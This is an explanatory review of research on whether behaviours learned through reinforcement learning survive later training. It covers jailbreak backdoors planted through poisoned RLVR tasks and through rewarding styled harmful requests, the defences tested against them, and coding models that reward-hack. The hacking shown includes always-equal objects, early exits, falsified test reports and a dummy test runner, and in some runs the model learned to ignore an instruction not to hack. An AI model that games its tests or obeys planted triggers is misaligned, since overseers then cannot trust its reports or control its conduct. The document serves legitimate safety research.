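# Whether behaviors taught by reinforcement learning survive later training

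## Training stages and what counts as survival

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Post-training runs in stages that update the same weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, so each stage starts from the result of the one before. Several of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and is trained toward the ones that score better. This can teach the model a behavior its developer does not want, either because an attacker arranged it or because the scoring had a flaw that nobody noticed. More training nearly always follows. If the behavior survives that training, the developer cannot rely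 on later stages to remove unwanted behaviors learned in earlier ones.

### The stages after pretraining

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training methods into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also called task reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models, raising the probability of each token in those answers. SFT does not mark any answers as bad, so outputs missing from the examples lose probability only as a side effect. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose training recipe later ones built on, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

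Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It favors whatever distinguishes the better answer from the worse one, and much of a model's tone and manner comes from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An older method first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains it to produce answers that score well. PPO calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than another learned model predicted, and makes the answer more or less likely accordingly. It also limits this adjustment, so that with a limit of 0.2, an answer with a positive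 advantage gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it. The usual setup also subtracts a penalty from the score for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point.

Task reinforcement learning dispenses with example answers. Its data are tasks with a check on the outcome, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a software repository with tests that must pass. Developers bundle tasks with their tools and scoring code into environment suites, and a model may train on several suites in turn. Each attempt at a task is a rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, and the group's scores have mean $\mu$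 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose one of four attempts passes and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The score also penalizes only what happens in the rollouts, so a hidden behavior that no rollout triggers does not lower the model's reward.

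A safety stage often comes last. It uses SFT or preference training on conversations, including some requests the model should refuse, and rewards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Not every recipe has a separate safety stage. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through a round of reinforcement learning and a further round of SFT, then finished with a mixture of checked reasoning problems and general preference rewards. Some newer recipes train specialist models separately with reinforcement learning and then merge them into one final model, so a behavior learned by one specialist reaches users only if it survives the merge. Lambert notes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not released the full details. Experiments on survival mostly use far shorter pipelines.

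Outsiders can influence several of these stages because developers do not make all of their own materials. Some developers start from another company's weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, another company's weights, then added more pretraining, a short stage of SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning. A supplier of weights controls all of the training before the handover but none of it afterward. Outsiders can also supply training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional misalignment* that post-training datasets come from external providers as well as from a developer's own teams. A developer who buys an environment suite gets the tasks, tools and scoring code together. The seller never handles the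 weights but decides what earns reward during one block of training. What an attacker needs depends on where that block falls in the training order.

### Implanted behaviors and how researchers measure them

An implanted behavior is one that training has put into a model and that the developer does not want. Some implanted behaviors appear on almost any input. Others, called backdoors, appear only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built both kinds into model organisms, which are models given a deliberate fault for researchers to study. They trained one model by SFT on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, four fifths of which included a hint naming a wrong option, and it learned to adopt the hinted answer. They trained another by SFT only on insecure code, and it gave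 harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who complained of boredom.

A model can learn a backdoor from a regularity in its training data, without anyone designing the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model behaved well on a standard set of open-ended questions. When they changed one of those questions to be set on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the misbehavior went beyond recipes.

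Two rates describe a backdoor. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, $\pi$ is the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger inserted, and $a^*$ the behavior the attacker wants. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ takes the average over inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behavior, and the false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it does so:

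$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big].$$

The two averages cover different inputs, so either can be high or low regardless of the other. The invented figures below are for three models, each tested on 100 inputs without the trigger and on the same 100 with it.

| Model | Shows the behavior, no trigger | Shows the behavior, trigger present | FTR | ASR |
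|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never implanted | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0% | 90% |
| Implanted, no trigger needed | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% |

A tester who runs only ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the first model from the second, and running more of them does not help. If the trigger happened to occur in one prompt out of 10,000, the backdoored model would misbehave about 0.9 times in 10,000 prompts, which is easy to miss or dismiss as noise. Real models can behave almost as differently with and without a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as code.

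An attack success rate also needs a comparison with a model that never had the behavior. For example, He and colleagues measured how often a model switches from the correct answer to the planted wrong option when the hint appears. Their first model organism, built on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, switched 70.3% of the time, but the original GPT-OSS-20B already did so 26.1% of the time. Small samples also make the measured rates less certain. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 triggered inputs in each setting, as is common in such work, and a score of zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

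### Removal, suppression and narrowing

If the attack success rate drops after further training, the behavior may be gone, or it may be dormant, or it may have retreated to situations that nobody tested. Removal means that it does not come back under further training. Suppression means that it is absent in tests but returns easily, and its return is reactivation. Narrowing means that it has disappeared from the kinds of input that the later training covered and persists in others. (Later training can also leave a behavior as it was, and studies of planted triggers differ a good deal on how often that happens.)

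Researchers studying backdoors in neural networks encountered the difference between removing a behavior and suppressing it before most of the current work on language models. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) retuned models in which a defense had lowered the attack success rate, and the backdoors returned within a few epochs, or passes through the data. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the neurons involved in the backdoor still responded in defended models much as they had before the defense.

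He et al. found a milder version of this in language models. They used SFT on correct reasoning to cut the hint-following rate of their GPT-OSS-20B model organism from 70.3% to 5.9%. They then trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, and the rate rose to 11.1%, a partial reactivation that was still well below the untouched model's 26.1%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same training barely changed the rate, from 3.9% to 4.5%. A low rate immediately after corrective training therefore did not guarantee that the rate would stay as low, though the behavior did not return strongly in either model.

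Narrowing is harder to spot, and the behavior can appear without further training. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4o, after SFT on insecure code, a further 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Its answers to standard questions became almost uniformly acceptable. With the code-format prompt, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt, while the untouched model gave no misaligned answers. That rate is small, and this experiment alone would be weak evidence for a separate category. Stronger evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat on its reward during reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that preference training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier effect remained on some evaluations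 of agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools. They suggest that the original training teaches both a general tendency and habits tied to particular contexts, and that the corrective training mostly affects the general tendency.

Telling the outcomes apart takes a test in stages:

1. Probe the model with the trigger present, on the kinds of input that the later training covered, and run the same inputs without it.
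2. Probe it in other kinds of task, above all those that resemble the data that planted the behavior.
3. Train the model further, then repeat both probes.

| Outcome | Trigger present, inputs the later training covered | Other kinds of task | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Absent | Absent | Still absent |
| Suppression | Absent | Absent | Returns |
| Narrowing | Absent | Present | No need to wait for it |

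For the third step, He and colleagues used both the data that had created the behavior and reasoning data unrelated to it. The original data are the harsher test, but they would teach the behavior to any model, so reactivation means that the behavior returns faster than a model without that history would learn it. Training on unrelated data avoids this problem and is closer to what a developer would do next. Neither test can prove that the behavior was removed, because a longer run might still bring it back.

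The procedure also assumes that the tester knows the trigger. Researchers who planted the behavior know it, but a developer who has bought weights or data usually does not. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who has not seen the faulty data would guess the right cues.

### Planting by example and planting by reward

Most experiments on survival teach the behavior through SFT on answers that display it. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, and those that contain the behavior are rewarded. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes this the main division among training methods. Off-policy methods learn from text supplied from outside, and on-policy methods learn from the model's own output.

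Training on examples can show a model an answer it would never have written, whereas a reward can only reinforce attempts the model has already made. He and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to train hint-following out of a Qwen3-4B model organism with GRPO alone. The model followed the hint so consistently that GRPO had little to compare among its attempts, and hint-following stayed at 74.8% while accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25.1%. After a short round of SFT, which put some honest answers among the attempts, GRPO brought hint-following down to 1.3%. An attacker who uses rewards to plant a behavior likewise has to find or create some occurrence of it before the reward can strengthen it.

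The source of the text matters even within supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes training the small model Qwen3.5-4B to argue for its own continued operation. Reasoning written by the larger GPT-4.1 produced a stronger trait than reasoning in Qwen's own words, but it also lowered Qwen's score more on a test of graduate-level science. In a separate experiment, later SFT on harmless data could erase a behavior that earlier SFT had installed, without reducing general ability. De la Fuente and Conmy limit these claims to SFT.

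The most direct comparison of reinforcement learning and SFT concerns inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts a statement that the misbehavior is acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as a sign of bad character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90% when the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, but that misaligned behavior still spread when they rewrote finished episodes to include such a statement and trained on them by SFT. Dubiński and colleagues offer a partial explanation from experiments that used only SFT and did not test reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own filtered answers, 11.6% of its responses were misaligned under the original inoculation prompt, against 21.6% after it trained on another model's answers. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement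 from training on its own answers.

Behaviors taught by reinforcement learning could be more or less likely to survive later training than behaviors taught by other training methods. A behavior that developed from the model's own attempts may be close to what the model would do anyway, in which case later training might change it little. But it may equally depend on the tasks used to reinforce it and fade once those tasks change.

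## Behaviors learned from reward: a jailbreak backdoor and cheating on coding tests

Researchers have used reward to teach language models two unwanted behaviors. A jailbreak backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Reward hacking makes a model pass the tests for a coding task without solving the task. In both cases, the model produces the behavior in some of its own attempts, and a check that scores only the outcome rewards it. Most of these experiments end once the model has learned the behavior, so there is much better evidence on how reward teaches a behavior than on how long the behavior lasts.

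### A jailbreak backdoor from tasks with checkable answers

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor by adding poisoned tasks to the data for task reinforcement learning (also called RLVR). The attacker only contributes tasks, as someone could by uploading a dataset for others to download, and cannot change the weights, the code that checks answers or the rule that turns a check into a score.

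A poisoned task combines a harmful request with an ordinary question that has a known answer. A long block of instructions surrounds both and serves as the trigger. These instructions tie the two together, so a model that refuses the harmful request also leaves the question unanswered. The checker grades only the answer to the ordinary question, so a refusal scores 0 and a response that complies and answers the question correctly scores 1.

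This works because safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests, but not always. As Guo and colleagues sampled more answers to each request, more of the requests got at least one harmful answer. GRPO amplifies those rare answers. Suppose one attempt in eight complies and scores 1 while the other seven refuse and score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the attempt that complied gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each refusal about −0.38. If all eight refuse, the model learns nothing from the task, a limit He and colleagues also ran into with GRPO. Guo and colleagues got around it by screening candidate tasks on other open models. Without the part of the screening that looked for successful attempts, the attack lost about three quarters of its effect.

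They mixed 200 poisoned tasks into 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, so 1.5% to 2.5% of the data was poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate for each of their five main models before training and after training on each mixture.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
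| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The average rose 55 points, from 14% to 69%. (The paper's abstract gives an average safety loss of 73%, which does not match these figures.) Training on clean tasks alone changed the rate by less than three points. The rate for a sixth model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason at length, rose from 22.5% to 84.2% on mathematics and to 79.6% on programming.

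Two features of the measurement make the backdoor look stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Their average score for harmful behavior in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which is a large increase but much smaller than a reader would expect from the 67% figure. The trigger text also has some effect without the backdoor training. On the JailbreakBench set of requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 18% of requests with the trigger added. The backdoored model reached 59%, so the training accounts for most of the effect but not all.

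Without the trigger, the backdoored models solved about as many problems as models trained only on clean tasks, and their scores on ordinary safety tests were within about a point. The safety score is a crude measure, since even the untouched models got only 28% to 38%. The overall reward during training also looked normal, so a developer watching the usual curves would have had no reason to stop the run.

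The attack needed about 200 poisoned tasks whatever the size of the clean dataset. Guo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, but their experiment does not test that explanation, because clean and poisoned tasks shared the same run and the model kept meeting poisoned tasks until training ended. Adding clean data alongside the poisoned tasks did little to weaken the attack, but the experiment leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training on clean tasks alone.

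### Defenses against the reward-planted backdoor

Guo and colleagues also compared their backdoor with one planted by SFT, using Qwen2.5-3B and 200 poisoned samples for each, and then applied four defenses. RPO adds a learned suffix to the system prompt, and Self-Reminder adds a sentence reminding the model to refuse harmful requests. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the second model does. CROW is the only defense that changes the suspect model's weights. It fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples, adding small disturbances to the input to simulate an unknown trigger, and trains the layers to respond consistently despite them.

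| Model | No defense | RPO | Self-Reminder | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 13.9% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Backdoor planted by SFT | 78.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Backdoor planted by reward | 68.9% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

SFT planted the backdoor with less data, reaching a 67.4% success rate with 50 examples, about what reward achieved with 200 tasks. But the reward-planted backdoor generalized better. On harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in the poisoned data, it succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the SFT one. It also withstood CleanGen and CROW far better. Guo and colleagues say this is because SFT teaches a shallow association between a trigger and a response, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do.

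The comparison cannot establish that, because the two backdoors differ in more than the training method. The SFT backdoor uses a single inserted word as its trigger, while the reward-planted backdoor uses a long set of instructions that makes even a model without the backdoor somewhat more compliant. A defense built around small disturbances to the input may work poorly against a trigger that fills most of the prompt, however the model learned it. The table also covers only one small model. A fair test would give both backdoors the same trigger and bring them to the same success rate before applying the defense.

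CROW, which uses 100 examples, is the closest the study comes to testing later training. Guo and colleagues did not put the backdoored models through safety training, preference training or further task reinforcement learning on clean data. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a different backdoor, planted through a reward model trained on tampered preference data, and measured its success rate at 26.9% before safety fine-tuning and 28.8% after. The rate was low to begin with, so its stability is only weak evidence that the backdoor is durable.

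Reinforcement learning can also create a triggered behavior by rewarding it directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded the open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten in a particular style and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 training steps, the share of new harmful requests it answered rose from 8% to 82% when they were written in that style, and barely changed when they were written plainly.

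Khursheed and colleagues then tested whether earlier training could protect a model. Before the bad reward, they taught some models a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. These models reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly the same rate as the unprotected model after 120. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65% by step 120. Adding the constitution to the prompt afterwards left refusals far below their original level. They call the setup contrived because the trigger appeared in half of every training batch and the attacker would need control of the reward. Their main experiments include no safety training after the backdoor is planted, so they show that good habits hold up poorly against a bad reward but don't test whether the backdoor would survive later safety training.

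### Cheating on coding tests in open models

Reward hacking can arise without an attacker, because a coding environment that gives full marks to any program that passes its tests also gives full marks to one that tampers with them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat this way in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked against this misalignment, which are diverse safety training with human feedback, preventing the hacking, and inoculation prompting.

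Outsiders could not repeat the Anthropic work directly because they lacked the model's weights and the training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with openly available parts in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The training tasks were hard competitive programming problems, excluding any that a stronger model could solve in one try. Three hacks worked in every environment. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test framework's report so that failures appeared as passes.

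The models learned about the hacks in two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the researchers trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the hacks, then gave the Olmo models a short round of SFT on ordinary instructions. The prompts in this setting did not mention the hacks. The researchers then trained the models in both settings with DAPO, a variant of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. In the reward, passing the tests counted four times as much as putting the reasoning in the right format.

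In the prompted setting they varied β, which sets the size of the KL penalty, trying 0, 0.005 and 0.02, plus 0.1 for Olmo 32B. All four models learned to hack at most values of β, despite the instruction not to. Lower penalties generally brought hacking on sooner, but Olmo 7B did not learn to hack with no penalty at all. A reader reproducing the work reported 100% hacking within 300 steps for the same model and setting, and Golechha and colleagues replied that different environments or settings could well explain the gap. In the document setting, where β was always 0, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not.

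The penalty did affect the models' written reasoning. With a higher β, they more often reasoned about a genuine solution and then submitted a hack anyway. Golechha and colleagues present this finding cautiously, as it rests on a few runs. Another reader deleted the written reasoning from one of their published checkpoints' responses and had the model continue from there, and it hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. For that checkpoint, at least, the hacking did not depend on the written reasoning.

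Misalignment appeared less consistently than hacking. Golechha and colleagues started from the six evaluations in the Anthropic study and dropped two that did not suit open models. They also replaced the graders, which had marked confused or garbled answers as misaligned. Their overall score appears to be an average over all six evaluations, with the two dropped ones counted as zero. The table shows some of their higher-scoring runs, with separate columns for the two evaluations where most of the misalignment appeared.

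| Setting | Model | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, β = 0.02 | Olmo 7B | 18% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Prompted, β = 0 | Olmo 32B | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| Prompted, β = 0 | GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Documents, run 1 | Olmo 7B | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Documents, run 2 | Olmo 7B | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Documents, run 1 | Olmo 32B | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
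| Documents, run 2 | Olmo 32B | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

For comparison, they trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to hack than after this clean training. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, because its clean version also drifted toward misalignment. In a third setting, caused by a configuration mistake, models trained on the documents also got the prompt describing the hacks. All four learned to hack, and GPT-OSS 120B came out less misaligned than its comparison models. For nearly all of these runs, the researchers picked the checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so the rates may differ from those at the end of training.

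### Runs that learned to hack and then stopped

One prompted run of Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped. Golechha and colleagues saw something similar in several long runs, where the reward collapsed to near zero and, with more training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Their clearest example is an Olmo 32B run on another set of programming problems. They cannot explain this pattern and do not know whether it is merely an instability in training.

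The hacking disappeared even though a hack would still have passed the tests. The model had not switched to honest solutions, because those would also have earned reward, and the reward was close to zero. It had apparently stopped producing anything that passed. A behavior learned from reward can evidently disappear while it would still be rewarded. But this does not suggest that a developer could train the behavior out, because whatever stopped the hacking also broke the rest of the model's performance on the task.

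The habit's return is just as hard to interpret. Golechha and colleagues did not compare the model with one that had never learned to hack, so we can't tell whether the old habit was reactivated. The environment also still rewarded the hack, so a model that hacked even occasionally would probably have picked the habit up again, whether or not the habit had been dormant.

Longer training does not always disturb reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended its runs on an easy coding dataset from 400 steps to 800. The hacking rate was nearly identical at both points for every random seed, and the paper concluded that training had converged. Two measurements could miss a collapse and recovery in between, but it would be odd for every run to collapse and then return to nearly the same rate. When the reward stays the same,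 collapses in hacking are probably the exception.

### Hacking without broad misalignment

Later in 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the synthetic documents and let the models find hacks for themselves. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty in varied coding environments, some designed so that no single trick would work everywhere. Both models learned to hack frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced its hacks. GPT-OSS found a near-universal trick even in an environment built to prevent one. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

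The habit carried over to environments the models had never seen, but unevenly. It was strongest in software tasks close to the training ones and in tasks where the scoring was easy to guess. Elsewhere the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Both models scored about zero on the six misalignment evaluations from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them, both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, with no wider change of character. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak, and that Kimi was especially hard to train.

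Their most useful test of persistence was an instruction, added partway through a run, that told the model in strong terms never to hack. They did not change how the model was rewarded. The reward it earned and its hacking both fell briefly, then climbed back. After about 50 steps under the instruction, the model hacked slightly more on a separate benchmark than before. In their transcripts, the model's reasoning never mentions the instruction. The model obeyed briefly, so it could still follow the instruction, but it then learned to ignore it because doing so earned more reward.

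Khursheed and colleagues tried rewarding good behavior instead of giving an instruction. Training gpt-oss-20b in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments raised its hacking rate from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding tasks, which can only be passed by hacking because the tests contradict the task. Models that had first learned the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. Khursheed and colleagues then used about a quarter of each training step for questions about the constitution and rewarded the models for following it, but hacking on the impossible tasks did not go down.

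They suggest that rules rewarded in single-turn conversation did not carry over to coding with tools. On text tasks that resembled conversation, the constitution-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model, even after being rewarded for hacking in code. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar split between chat and agentic tasks. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, however, the corrective reward ran at the same time as the reward for hacking. A developer who noticed the problem would stop the bad reward first, and the correction might then work better.

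### Hacking tendencies planted by documents

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tracked a tendency toward reward hacking through several kinds of post-training. The researchers changed this tendency with text rather than reward, by continuing the pretraining of several models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One collection described a Claude that always hacks when it can, and another described a Claude that never does. Neither contained examples of hacking. In the largest of a series of internal test models, the first collection raised hacking on a set of invented office-style tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller Claude model, the first collection raised hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%.

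They then gave copies of the Haiku model different kinds of post-training. Formatting reinforcement learning rewarded only the layout of the answer, so it changed little else. The more realistic methods were several versions of SFT on assistant conversations, and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. Some HHH versions used a visible scratchpad for the model's reasoning and others used a hidden one. The table shows what happened to the effects of the documents that described a hacking Claude.

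| Effect of the documents | After formatting RL | After SFT | After HHH RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the test function | Rare but raised: 0.09% of attempts, against 0.02% | Gone | Gone |
| Deceptive behavior | Raised | Gone | Gone, except 1.5% against 0.1% with an open scratchpad |
| Hacking on office-style tasks | Raised | Slightly raised, possibly by chance | Slightly raised, possibly by chance |
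| Reasoning about how to get reward | Raised | Under 1 point | Under 1 point with a hidden scratchpad |
| Agreeing with the user's politics | Raised | None after the production mix of data | Mixed, with no clear pattern |

Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the most harmful effects and weakened the subtler ones without eliminating them. The remaining effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which already carry the tendency. The same reasoning would apply to a behavior taught by reward, but they did not test one. They ran SFT and HHH reinforcement learning separately and expect that running one after the other would remove more.

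One further experiment comes close to a proper test of reactivation. Hu and colleagues started with models that all showed little reasoning about reward after SFT aimed only at helpfulness. They then trained these models in a simple environment that accepted both honest and hacked solutions. Hacking increased in every model, but reasoning about how to maximize reward became substantially more common in the models that had earlier been trained on documents about a Claude that hacks than in the others. The runs at the UK institute had no comparison models without that history. SFT had suppressed the tendency without removing it, and a reward that tolerated hacking brought it back. However, the documents were far more concentrated than anything in normal pretraining, and the tendency that came back was a style of reasoning rather than hacking itself.

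### What remains unmeasured

For behaviors planted by reward, most of the missing experiments are ordinary next steps in a developer's pipeline. One is to continue training Guo and colleagues' backdoored model on clean tasks only, measuring the triggered success rate along the way. The same model could then go through the usual safety training, both SFT on refusals and preference training. There is some reason to expect the backdoor to last, since clean tasks would never trigger it. But training on them still changes the weights, and nobody has measured how much of the backdoor this erases.

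The equivalent experiment for reward hacking would be to repair the tests and continue training. The UK institute already has suitable environments, because it trained its comparison models with the hacks disabled from the start. A model that had learned to hack could continue training in these environments, where a hack would earn nothing and an honest solution would still earn full marks. Hacking appears in rollouts without any trigger, so GRPO could train against it directly, provided that some attempts solved the task honestly. Neither Golechha and colleagues nor Yudelson and Ivanov report making this switch. The one public incident, the goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, was an accident and cannot substitute for a controlled experiment.

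There is also no matched comparison between behaviors planted by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Such a comparison would plant the same behavior, with the same trigger, in two copies of a model, one by each method. It would bring both copies to the same success rate and then give them the same later training. A third copy that never had the behavior would show whether either of the others relearns it unusually fast. Without this comparison, the published results don't show whether a higher success rate after later training comes from the planting method, a higher initial success rate or a different trigger.

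## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, explains why the GPT-5 models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It is the only public case of a laboratory tracing a habit taught by reward across several generations of its own models. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that one user got an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". The habit was harmless, but it arose in a full production pipeline. Nearly all the figures are OpenAI's own.

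### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. It does not give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

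The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time it was clearly concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could pick. Each personality put a particular system prompt in front of the conversation. The prompt for "Nerdy" asked for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

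OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that its models had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the preference, but even a small preference can be enough to reinforce the habit. Suppose four attempts at a task score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, and the last one mentions a goblin. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is about 0.017. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the goblin answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone passing attempt among three failures. OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used, and some other algorithms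 don't divide by the standard deviation.

### The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without it, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, mentions without it might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

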